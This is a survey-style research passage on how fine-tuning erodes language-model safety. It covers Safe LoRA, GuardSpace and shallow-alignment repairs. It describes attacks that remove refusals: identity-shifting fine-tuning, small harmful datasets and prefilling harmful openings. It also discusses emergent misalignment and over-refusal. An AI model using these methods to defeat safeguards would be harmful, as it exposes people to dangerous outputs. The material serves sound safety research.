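# What repairing safety after fine-tuning shows about why it was lost

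## How fine-tuning erodes safety, and how a repair can point to the cause

Safety erosion is a language model's loss of safe behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, through further training. It happens when someone trains a finished model on harmful examples, but it also happens when every example is harmless. Researchers have offered three main explanations, and each suggests its own repair, a change to the damaged model meant to restore the safe behavior. Many of these repairs work, but that alone does not confirm the explanations behind them, because a repair might work for other reasons.

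### Weights, activations and the weight update

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and stay the same from one request to the next. The model combines the words in the request with these weights in layer after layer of arithmetic. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every request. Some repairs permanently edit the weights, while others change only the activations as the model runs.

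Developers train a chat model first on a great mass of text, then to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller dataset, say a few thousand questions and answers about tax law. It adjusts the weights so that the answers in the dataset become more probable. Write W for one of the model's weight matrices before fine-tuning and W′ for the same matrix afterward. The weight update is

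ΔW = W′ − W.

All of fine-tuning's effects on the model, wanted or not, come from these weight differences, ΔW. Anyone who has both versions of the model can compute ΔW by subtraction, without seeing the training data, and can then try to remove the part that damages safety.

Full fine-tuning may change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method that leaves W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, whose product becomes the update:

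ΔW = (α/r) BA,

where α is a scaling factor. A matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at r = 16 hold about 131,000 between them. The price is that the update can shift the matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions.

To measure safety, researchers send the model a list of harmful requests and compute the share that it answers unsafely. This share is called the attack success rate, even when the requests involve no attack. To decide which answers are unsafe, researchers use either a judge, usually another language model with a scoring guide, or a keyword rule that looks for phrases such as "I cannot". Rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same requests and scoring.

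### The finding of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how fine-tuning affects the safety of two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gathered 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 for harm. Their harmfulness rate, a strict form of the attack success rate, is the share of answers that scored 5. To test fine-tuning on harmless data, they used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of instructions with helpful answers, and trained for a single pass.

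| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, one pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, one pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| 100 harmful examples, five passes | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Harmless data did much less damage than harmful data, but people who train on harmless data have no reason to expect any. Qi and colleagues guessed that the new training had made the models forget their safety training, or that the aim of being helpful had worked against it.

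In another experiment, they wrote ten examples with no toxic content, in which the model either declared itself an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" or carried out a harmless instruction after a set phrase of agreement. Ten passes over these examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. The training changed both the character the model professed and the first words of its answers, so the result doesn't show which change caused the increase.

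Papers from 2026 still find that fine-tuning on harmless data erodes safety in newer models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, saw the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rise from 6.2% to 75.4% after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked a safety score for Qwen3-8B that fell from about 5 to below 1 during training on 5,000 Dolly examples.

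### Three explanations and the repairs they suggest

The interference explanation is that fine-tuning changes weights that safe behavior depends on. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that safety depends on a small set of directions among the weights, and that an update that starts at right angles to them bends into them during training. The matching repair is projection, which keeps only the part of the weight update that lies in a chosen set of directions, or only the part outside it. For example, in *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and Yu (2024) project the LoRA weights of selected layers onto a subspace they associate with safety.

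According to the shallow-alignment explanation, the weakness lies in the original safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this training mainly changed the first few words of answers, so small shifts in how the model begins an answer undo it. If so, restoring the opening should be enough to restore safety, for instance by starting the answer with words of refusal and letting the model continue.

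According to the persona-shift explanation, fine-tuning moves the model toward a different character that behaves less safely. The best evidence for this comes from emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in single fields such as car maintenance and found a "toxic persona" direction in its activations. Adding this direction strengthened misalignment, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment. The explanation therefore suggests repairing a model by steering, which means adding or subtracting such directions. Steering can use features like this one or persona vectors, which Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) describe in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* as behavioral directions in activation space. In *Data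 Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered misaligned versions of open-weight models back to nearly their original rates of misalignment.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Guo and colleagues trace the loss to the last layers, where the fine-tuned model still carries a signal for refusal but a stronger signal for compliance overrides it. Their account includes altered weights, as interference requires, and places the failure close to the output, as shallow alignment would suggest. Assuming that exactly one of the three explanations is true is a simplification, but it makes it easier to see how much a repair can prove.

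### From a cure to a cause

Doctors have met the same problem with nitroglycerin. The drug relieves chest pain that comes from diseased coronary arteries, but it can also relieve other pains, such as those from spasms of the esophagus, so relief can be weak evidence of heart disease. Sadovsky (2004), in *Active CAD and Chest Pain Relief with Nitroglycerin*, summarizes a study of 459 patients in which the drug brought relief to 35% of those with active coronary disease and 41% of those without. At those rates, relief would lower a patient's probability of having the disease from 50% to about 46%. An editorial that Sadovsky reports accepts that relief is a poor guide to the cause of acute pain, but considers it useful for diagnosing chronic, stable chest pain.

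For a damaged model, let C be a candidate cause and S the event that a repair succeeds. Bayes' theorem gives

P(C | S) = P(S | C) P(C) / P(S),

where P(S) adds up the chance of success under every candidate cause, weighting each by its prior probability. Suppose that three causes are equally likely at the outset and that a repair works 90% of the time when its own cause is the true one. If it works 60% of the time under either of the others, a success raises its cause from 33% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6), or about 43%. If it works only 10% of the time otherwise, the same success raises the cause to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 82%. The repair is equally good at its own job in both cases. All that differs is how often it works when its explanation is false.

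By the same rule, if the less selective repair fails, the probability of the cause it targets drops from 33% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4), about 11%, which is a larger change than success would have produced. This assumes that the repair would work 90% of the time if that cause were the real one, and poor implementation could make the true rate lower. A repair can also distinguish some causes but not others. If one works 90% of the time under both interference and shallow alignment, but 10% of the time under persona shift, its success leaves interference and shallow alignment at 47% each and persona shift at 5%.

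These percentages are invented, and it is hard to estimate how likely a real repair is to work if the explanation is false. For some repairs that chance looks high. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that starting a response with the first words of a refusal makes even models that never had safety training answer mostly safely, so the success of this method on a fine-tuned model is weak evidence that the old safety training survives. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a model that was misaligned after training on insecure code and fully suppressed the misalignment by training it on 200 harmless examples. That repair might well work whichever explanation is true.

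*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a more selective result. Retraining one narrow ability reduced misalignment after training on two kinds of bad data that had degraded the ability, but not after training on a third kind that had left it intact. We would expect this pattern if losing the ability caused the misalignment. However, in one of the two successful cases, the ability had declined only slightly, yet retraining it reduced misalignment a lot. The paper suggests that the retraining may have accidentally restored other abilities.

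The starting odds should also be based on evidence. *Objective Matters* (2026) measured persona drift after fine-tuning on harmless tasks and found that most shifts at small and medium amounts of training were too small to distinguish from chance. It measured only the "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), and a character can change in other ways. Still, persona shift probably deserves less than a third of the initial probability as an explanation for safety erosion from harmless data.

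### Prevention and repair

Changing the fine-tuning itself to prevent the loss of safety shows what the damage required, whereas a repair shows what is enough to restore safety afterward. Suppose researchers freeze certain weights during fine-tuning, and the model still learns its task and keeps its refusals. Then the damage in that training run required changes to those weights. If they instead let the damage happen and restore the refusals by editing the same weights, the edit was enough, but the damage may have arisen elsewhere, because a strong enough push toward refusal can outweigh a fault that it leaves unchanged.

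A repair at certain layers can restore safety even when freezing those layers during fine-tuning does not prevent its loss. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, restored refusal in models fine-tuned on harmful examples by putting the original model's activations back at a certain depth. When they repeated the training with a hundred harmful examples and froze every layer up to that depth, the models still lost refusal.

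Several well-known results that people often cite beside repairs are about prevention, so they don't show what would bring refusals back in a model that has already lost them. In 2023 Qi and colleagues mixed refusals of harmful requests into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. After fine-tuning, the harmfulness rate was 31.8% without these refusals, 19.7% with 500 of them, and 22.1% with 1,000. The larger set brought no further gain, and the rate stayed above the model's original 5.5%. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning can shift the probabilities of an answer's first words. This also changes the training, as does using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.

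### What a test of a repair has to include

An experiment should try to measure how often a repair would work if its explanation were false. The usual method is a matched control, a repair of equal size that lacks the feature on which the explanation rests. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) uses one, although there the wording of the prompt, not fine-tuning, caused the loss of refusal. Shifting the activations along the refusal direction, which promotes refusal, restored refusal in 11 of 13 selected cases (85%), while an equally large shift in a random direction restored it in 1 of 13 (8%). Those rates are close to the favorable case in the arithmetic above, and they make it hard to believe that just any disturbance of that size would work. They don't show why refusal was lost, because a push toward refusal might restore it whatever the cause.

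If a repair acts on several directions at once, its control has to act on the same number of directions, or rank. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls a random control of matched rank mandatory because different features overlap in the same directions. A random set of directions may therefore affect some of the same behavior by chance.

Even with a matched control, a safety test needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. The harmless requests should preferably sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports a fine-tuned model that refused 100% of harmful prompts while its score for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, rose from 2.8 to 15.6. Repairs that train on refusals risk causing over-refusal.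 *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains that harmful requests also contain harmless cues, and a model can learn to refuse in response to those.

The remaining check is whether the model can still perform the task it was fine-tuned for. Deleting the whole weight update, ΔW, restores the original model's refusals exactly but also removes the new skill, and shrinking ΔW partly does both. *RefusalGuard*, which proposes a way to prevent the loss of safety, therefore reports accuracy on mathematics problems alongside its safety results. The check matters as much for diagnosis as for usefulness. If refusals return only as fast as the new skill disappears, the repair may just have undone the training, which would restore refusals under any of the three explanations.

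## The interference explanation and repairs that project the weight update

The main reason to believe the interference explanation is that refusal seems to depend on a small part of a model. Springer and colleagues cite a 2024 pruning experiment in which Wei, Huang and colleagues found that deleting a particular 3% of a model's weights made safe behavior collapse, while deleting a random 3% had almost no effect. If so few weights carry refusal, fine-tuning can destroy it while the rest of the model keeps working. This matches what usually happens when safety erodes, since the model still writes well and follows instructions, including harmful ones.

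Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, did the opposite, adding refusals to finished models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA only on safe answers to harmful requests. Its attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts meant to get around refusals, fell from 40.05% to 7.80%, while its accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 71.2% to 70.2%. Full fine-tuning on safety examples alone cut the attack success rate to 0.05% but lowered accuracy to 60.4%. Mou and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the LoRA update, which was largely at right angles to the directions that the original weights use. So refusal can occupy its own directions, but a chat model's original safety training may not keep it equally separate.

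Harmless training often damages safety, which is hard to explain by interference if safety depends on only a small share of the directions in weight space. If an update pointed in a random direction, about d/n of its squared length would lie in any d chosen directions, where n is the number of weights. With a million safety directions in a model of seven billion weights, that share is 0.014%, so harmless training should almost never damage safety.

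### How training can bend toward safety directions

Springer and colleagues answer that fine-tuning can start out at right angles to the safety directions and still curve into them. Write θ for the full list of a model's weights, θ* for their values before fine-tuning, and g for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights along −g. For a small change Δθ, the loss of safety is roughly

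½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly a small step in each direction alters the probabilities of the model's answers to safety-related requests. The theory then needs three conditions:

1. F has a few large eigenvalues, and the rest add up to almost nothing. The eigenvectors that belong to the large ones span a safety-sensitive subspace. Call the projection onto it P.
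2. Training hardly moves in that subspace at first: the length of Pg is at most a small number ε.
3. The gradient turns toward the subspace as training proceeds. Formally, ‖F^½ P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where (∇g)g describes how the gradient changes as the model moves along it.

A toy case illustrates the third condition. Let x be the model's position along a single safety direction and y its position along a task direction, both starting at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss near the start be −y − kxy. At first, training increases only y, because x does not affect the loss while y is 0. Once y has grown, increasing x also lowers the loss, at a rate of ky. After a short training time t, y is about t and x is about kt²/2. If moving by x reduces safety by ½λx², safety has fallen by about λk²t⁴/8.

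Springer and colleagues derive the same fourth-power growth for the general case, with a constant that rises with γ, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. If the gradient had pointed into the safety subspace from the start, the damage would have grown with t², and doubling the time would only have quadrupled it. A fourth-power curve is nearly flat at first and then climbs steeply, which would fit reports that refusals persist for some steps and then disappear quickly.

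Support for this law is thin so far. The proof has an error term of order t³, which at small t is larger than t⁴ (ten times larger at t = 0.1), so the bound guarantees growth only if the true error is smaller than the proof allows. The experiments did not track harm against training time. They did test the first condition, and the eigenvalues of F, estimated from 100 safe answers, fell off steeply.

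Springer and colleagues also tested whether updates that overlap more with the sensitive directions do more harm. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets and computed an overlap score for each update, essentially ΔWᵀFΔW with ΔW flattened into a vector and compressed. Under full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. The exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had picked for their tendency to break safety. Training on them raised Llama's average harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale of 1 to 5, but their overlap score was similar to that of harmless data, so fine-tuning can erode safety even when the measured overlap is low. Under LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harm. The score also grows with the square of the update's size, so a high value may reflect a larger update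 rather than a more harmful direction.

The paper calls the loss of safety inevitable once its conditions hold. Its results suggest that the conditions don't always hold, or that the loss can grow too slowly to matter. After LoRA training on 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen's harmfulness score rose from 1.24 to 3.63, while Llama's went from 1.11 to 1.10.

Springer and colleagues call a fixed projection, which computes the safety directions once and keeps updates out of them, a "snapshot solution", and expect it to fail unless the directions are repeatedly recomputed. The toy case shows that this prediction needs an extra assumption. A developer who inspects only the first gradient will see no movement along x and wrongly approve the dataset, but a projection that removes the x-part of every step holds x at 0, however curved the loss is. Such a projection fails only if the safety directions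 rotate as the weights change, so that it blocks movement along the wrong ones. The main theorem holds the directions fixed, and an appendix treats their rotation as a correction. Similarly, subtracting the finished update's part in the safety subspace after training cancels the movement into that subspace, whichever route training took, provided that the old directions are still the ones that matter.

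### Safe LoRA step by step

The best-known projection repair is Safe LoRA, which needs no data and no further training. For each weight matrix that LoRA has changed, Hsu and colleagues start by subtracting an unaligned model from an aligned one:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.

In practice, the aligned model is the released chat model, and the unaligned one is the base model it was made from. V therefore contains everything that turned a text predictor into an assistant, and refusal is only part of that. The results were nearly the same when the unaligned model was instead a chat model that had lost its safety through harmful training.

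The second step builds a matrix from V that will act on the update. There are two versions:

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ (exact) and C = VVᵀ/‖V‖ (fast),

where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Next comes a comparison of the update before and after multiplication, by their cosine similarity:

s = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖).

The angle brackets mean the sum of the products of matching entries. If s is below a threshold τ, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, it leaves ΔW unchanged. Instead of using a threshold, the user can choose a number K and project the K matrices with the lowest similarity.

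Hsu and colleagues applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices of the attention layers, 64 in total in Llama-2-7B-Chat. After training on dialogue summaries mixed with some harmful examples, they set τ to 0.35, and seven matrices (11%) fell below it. After training on purely harmful data, they projected all 64.

### Onto the alignment directions, not away from them

Safe LoRA keeps the part of the weight update that lies in the alignment directions and discards the rest. People often describe it, incorrectly, as removing the part that interferes with safety.

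In a two-dimensional example, the safety direction is (1, 0) and the update is (0.6, 0.8). Projecting the update onto the safety direction leaves (0.6, 0), and projecting it away from that direction leaves (0, 0.8). On the plain interference view, the 0.6 component is harmful because it changes something that safety depends on, while the 0.8 component is harmless. Projecting onto the safety direction would then keep all the damage and remove the new skill.

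*Safe LoRA* starts from a different hypothesis, that updates become dangerous when they leave the directions in which alignment training moved the weights. In the example, the similarity between (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0) is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 would trigger the projection but a threshold of 0.5 would not. Projecting onto these directions ignores sign, so it can keep updates that undo alignment training. It turns the update (−0.6, 0.8) into (−0.6, 0), which points back toward the unaligned model. The exact matrix Ĉ would also leave an update of −V unchanged, even though that update would turn the chat model back into the base model.

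*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) follows the plain interference view. It splits the LoRA update into an alignment-sensitive part, P(ΔW), and a task part, (I − P)(ΔW), and guards against the sensitive part. It takes the alignment-sensitive directions from the Fisher matrix, as the curvature theory does, then checks them by making artificial updates along each one and measuring how much refusal changes. The check is needed because a direction might have a large eigenvalue for reasons unrelated to safety.

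However, both operations shorten the update. Projection onto the safety direction shortened the example update from 1 to 0.6, and projection away from it shortened the update to 0.8. Either could restore some refusals just by making the update smaller, so testing whether direction matters requires a control matched for length.

### What the two matrices compute

The exact matrix has a more basic problem. In Llama-2-7B the query and value matrices are square, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and so is V. The formula for Ĉ requires an inverse of VᵀV, which exists for a square V only if V has full rank. But then V has an inverse too, and

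Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V V⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I.

If V is square and has full rank, its columns span the whole space, so the exact projector is the identity and leaves every update unchanged. The similarity between the original and projected updates is then always 1, and no threshold below 1 selects anything. The projection can discard part of an update only if V has more rows than columns, or if V lacks full rank and the user replaces the inverse with a generalized inverse.

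Hsu and colleagues nevertheless report that Ĉ lowered Llama-2's harmfulness score after harmful training to 1.18, compared with 4.66 without repair, which an identity matrix could not have done. Perhaps V lacked full rank, or rounding errors made the inverse inaccurate. Such errors can easily occur because forming VᵀV squares the ratio of V's largest singular value to its smallest.

However, the published results, and so the method that people cite, use the fast matrix rather than Ĉ. The example code in the paper's overview figure defines the operator as the fast matrix, VVᵀ/‖V‖. In the comparison of the two matrices, the fast one has a harmfulness score of 1.055 and a utility score of 6.34 after harmful training, the same figures that the main results give for Safe LoRA.

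The fast matrix is not a projection. Let V have singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, each with an output direction uᵢ. Then

C = Σᵢ (σᵢ² / ‖V‖) uᵢuᵢᵀ,

so C multiplies the update's component along uᵢ by σᵢ²/‖V‖. A true projection multiplies each component by 1 or 0. Here the factor depends on how much alignment training changed the weights along that direction, and squaring exaggerates the differences.

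Suppose V is diagonal with entries 0.2 and 0.1. Because V has full rank, the exact matrix leaves an update of (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. The fast matrix multiplies the first component by 0.179 and the second by 0.045, giving about (0.107, 0.036). This makes the first component four times larger relative to the second and shortens the update by 89%.

Real matrices probably shrink the update more. For a square V, the average of the factors σᵢ²/‖V‖ equals the root-mean-square size of V's entries. If alignment training typically changed a weight by 0.001, C would multiply an average component by 0.001. A few directions with very large singular values could keep most of their length, or even grow, but the rest of the update would almost vanish. Cosine similarity doesn't measure this shrinkage, because it compares only directions.

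Hsu and colleagues' justification also matches neither formula. It treats V as a single vector in the space of all matrices, and projecting onto that vector would turn every update into a multiple of V. A method that did this could hardly preserve a new skill.

### What Safe LoRA achieved

The original Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 3.03%. The table below includes MT-Bench, a set of general questions on which GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10. Rouge-1 measures how much the words in a summary overlap with those in a reference summary.

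| Training data | Attack success rate, LoRA → Safe LoRA | Utility: original, LoRA, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.76% → 3.03% | MT-Bench 6.31, 4.54, 6.34 |
| Alpaca | 86.67% → 6.67% | MT-Bench 6.31, 5.06, 5.62 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries, 100 harmful examples | 45.45% → 8.79% | Rouge-1 34%, 50.66%, 49.79% |
| Dialogue summaries only | 9.70% → 3.94% | Rouge-1 34%, 49.57%, 50.96% |

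The result on purely harmful data is the most striking but probably the least informative. After Hsu and colleagues projected every matrix, the attack success rate matched the original model's to two decimal places, and the utility score was almost the same. When they repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning, projection again brought the attack success rate down to 3.03%, from 95.45%. A projection that deleted nearly all of the update would produce the same results, and because the harmful examples taught no skill, we can't rule this out by checking whether a skill survived.

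The Alpaca result has a similar weakness. Training lowered the MT-Bench score, so the recovery from 5.06 to 5.62 may also be a partial return to the original model. The attack success rate also exaggerates the damage here because it comes from a keyword rule. GPT-4 gave the fine-tuned model an average harmfulness of only 2.25 out of 5, which means many of its answers contained no refusal phrase but were not very harmful. Safe LoRA lowered this score to 1.09.

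The dialogue summaries provide better evidence, because the original model was poor at the task. Projecting seven matrices removed most of the damage and lowered Rouge-1 by less than one point. When harmful examples made up half of the data, Hsu and colleagues projected 34 matrices. The attack success rate fell from 80.91% to 10.30%, and Rouge-1 stayed at 49.71%. Shrinking the whole update evenly would hardly have preserved the model's summarizing ability this well, so some of the matrices evidently mattered more for the damage than for the summaries.

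This is what we would expect if the interference explanation were right. The repair also has an advantage over pushing a model toward refusal, because it mostly removes changes that fine-tuning made and adds little of its own. But removing the right parts of the update would also reverse a shift in the opening words of answers or in the model's character.

Projection worked less well on other models. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Hsu and colleagues had to project about 35% of the matrices to lower the rate after mixed dialogue training from 20.61% to 10.30%. They attribute this to the model's weaker alignment. In Gemma, the rate fell from 93.33% to 32.42%, still far above the original 2.12%, and Rouge-1 dropped by more than three points.

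### How the method fared in later work

*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) found that Safe LoRA performed poorly with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the aligned model and used Zephyr-7B instead. It concludes that the aligned model has to be strong for the projection to work. That makes sense if V is mostly a record of alignment training, because a model with little safety training would then yield a V that captures little about safety.

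The threshold doesn't carry over between studies either. *Dialectics of Alignment* used values of 0.85 and 0.95, far above the 0.35 for dialogue summaries. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, set it at 0.5 without tuning when they applied Safe LoRA to models that had learned three tasks in succession. The similarity depends on V's singular values as well as on the update, so there is no reason to expect one threshold to suit every model.

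*Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) also compares each layer's update with its projected version, but only to find suspect layers. It then deletes those layers' updates entirely and reports better results than earlier methods. If deletion works at least as well as projection, the part of the update that projection preserves can't contribute much to safety.

In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained three models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) mixed with unsafe examples, and used a classifier to judge the models' answers to harmful requests.

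| Model | Attack success rate: original, LoRA, Safe LoRA | Mathematics accuracy: original, LoRA, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.4%, 56.0%, 36.0% | 13.8%, 23.8%, 23.6% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 4.8%, 30.0%, 10.4% | 49.0%, 66.4%, 50.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 2.0%, 50.0%, 6.0% | 77.2%, 69.8%, 77.0% |

After Safe LoRA, Llama-2 kept its skill in mathematics but also most of the loss of safety. Qwen regained most of its safety but lost almost all of its gain in mathematics. Fine-tuning had made Gemma worse at mathematics, and Safe LoRA reversed that too. The results for Qwen and Gemma look like a return to the original model. When the mathematics data contained no unsafe examples, Safe LoRA changed neither Llama-2's attack success rate (8.8%) nor its accuracy (24.6%), presumably because no matrix fell below the threshold.

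Safe LoRA did better on simpler tasks. After Llama-2 was fine-tuned on SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as favorable or unfavorable, Safe LoRA cut its attack success rate from 48.0% to 11.2%. Accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 89.2%, compared with 28.9% for the original model. Zhang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so they may not have chosen its thresholds as carefully as they could have, and better thresholds might have improved its results on all tasks.

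### Keeping the update away from harmful requests

Their own method, GuardSpace, works in the opposite direction to Safe LoRA. It also acts during fine-tuning, which makes it prevention and not repair. Zhang and colleagues first run a few hundred harmful prompts through the original model and collect the activations that enter each weight matrix as the columns of a matrix X. They then look for input directions that these activations never use, known as the null space of XXᵀ, and build a projector P onto them. During training, P multiplies the LoRA update from the right. Since PX = 0,

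(W + ΔW P)X = WX.

The update has no effect on the sampled harmful prompts, whatever the model learns. Safe LoRA multiplies the update from the left, which limits what the update can add to a matrix's output. Multiplying from the right limits which inputs the update acts on.

The equation holds exactly only for directions that the harmful prompts never use. The main experiments used 520 prompts of several tokens each, which probably use nearly all of the 4,096 input directions at least slightly, so in practice the method must treat some of the discarded directions as unused even though the prompts use them slightly. The sample also has to resemble the harmful requests the model will receive later. With 120 prompts, Llama-2's attack success rate after mathematics training was 24.8%, and with more than 220 it settled at about 4% to 6%.

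GuardSpace has a second component, which initializes the LoRA matrices from the parts of the original weights that matter least for harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the two components separately on Llama-2 with the mathematics data and found that the projector accounted for nearly all of the reduction in attack success rate. The rate was 56.0% with ordinary LoRA, 52.0% with the initialization alone, 5.2% with the projector alone, and 3.6% with both.

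These experiments also bear on the curvature theory, which predicts that a fixed projection will eventually fail. The projector P stays fixed throughout training, and in a run of eight epochs (passes over the data), it kept the attack success rate near its floor throughout. Without it, the rate rose above 20% after six or seven epochs. The predicted failure therefore did not occur within that run. This isn't a direct test of the theory, because GuardSpace finds its directions from activations rather than the Fisher matrix, and a longer run or a larger update might still rotate the directions that matter.

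GuardSpace's success is weaker evidence about the cause than it seems, because its constraint would also prevent erosion if the shallow-alignment or persona-shift explanation were correct. If every matrix produces the same output for a harmful request as it did before fine-tuning, the model will begin its answer with the same words and show the same character. The result does show that the model did not have to lose its refusals to learn the task. With the projector, its handling of harmful requests stayed nearly the same, and its mathematics accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 28.6% without the projector.

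## The shallow-alignment explanation and repairs of the first words of an answer

A model can refuse almost every harmful request and still be ready to write the harmful answer once something gets it started. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful answer to it, with tokens h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. The probability that the model writes h is a product:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) · π(h₂ | x, h₁) · π(h₃ | x, h₁, h₂) · …

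If safety training pushes the first factor close to zero, the whole product is close to zero, even if the others stay as high as before. Qi and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment. A shallowly aligned model does well on ordinary safety tests because it begins its answers there with a refusal. But fine-tuning can undo its safety just by making that opening less likely.

### How aligned and base models differ, word by word

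Chat models open their refusals in very few ways. On the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma-7B chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To find out where safety training had acted, Qi and colleagues paired each request with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safety. They gave the same partial answer to a chat model and to the base model behind it, and compared the two models' predictions for the next token. Their measure was the KL divergence at each position k:

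D(k) = Σ π_chat(v) log [π_chat(v) / π_base(v)],

where the sum runs over every token v that could come next, and both probabilities depend on the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. D(k) is zero if the two models agree exactly. For both Llama and Gemma, it was far higher at the first few tokens than later. In the middle of a harmful answer, the chat model predicted the next token much as its base model did.

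This comparison reflects all of chat training, not just the safety part. Chat training also gives answers to harmless requests a standard opening, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", so some of the peak at the start may have nothing to do with safety. The curve for harmless requests might have a similar shape, but Qi and colleagues plotted only the curve for harmful ones.

Prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the first tokens of the answer and lets the model continue, gives more direct evidence. When Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat with five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1%. With 40 tokens it was 57.0%, not far below the base model's 68.6% without prefilling. So most of the chat model's safety advantage disappeared once the answer had a harmful opening.

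Qi and colleagues point to the data to explain why safety training mostly affects the first words of an answer. People who write example answers hardly ever begin with something harmful and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on rewards for its own answers, and once these all begin with refusals, it seldom produces the harmful continuations that a low reward could discourage.

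Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that training on later words teaches a model little, because a base model can already finish a refusal. They measured the probability that two Llama base models gave each successive token in refusals and in harmful answers. In both kinds of answer, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then stayed high. Training raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so a token with a high probability has little effect on the weights.

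Lyu and colleagues prove that learning concentrates on the early tokens, but the proof assumes that the model's probability for each later token gets close to 1. The probabilities they describe are around 0.5. At that level, each later token still provides half of the maximum training signal, and a refusal can have hundreds of them. They answer that many wordings mean the same thing, so 0.5 for one exact token is already high. If so, most of what a model learns from the later tokens is phrasing.

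If shallow alignment makes a model fragile, deeper safety training should make it more robust. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. Half of the time, the example answer was an ordinary refusal; otherwise, it began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal. Prefilling 40 harmful tokens then succeeded only 4.5% of the time. The new model was also more resistant to later fine-tuning. After training on dialogue summaries, its attack success rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original chat model. After training on 100 harmful examples, the rates were 55.2% and 88.9%, respectively. These results support the explanation, but the ordinary refusals in the extra training might have helped on their own. A control model trained on 256 ordinary refusals would show how much the depth contributed.

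### What fine-tuning does to the opening

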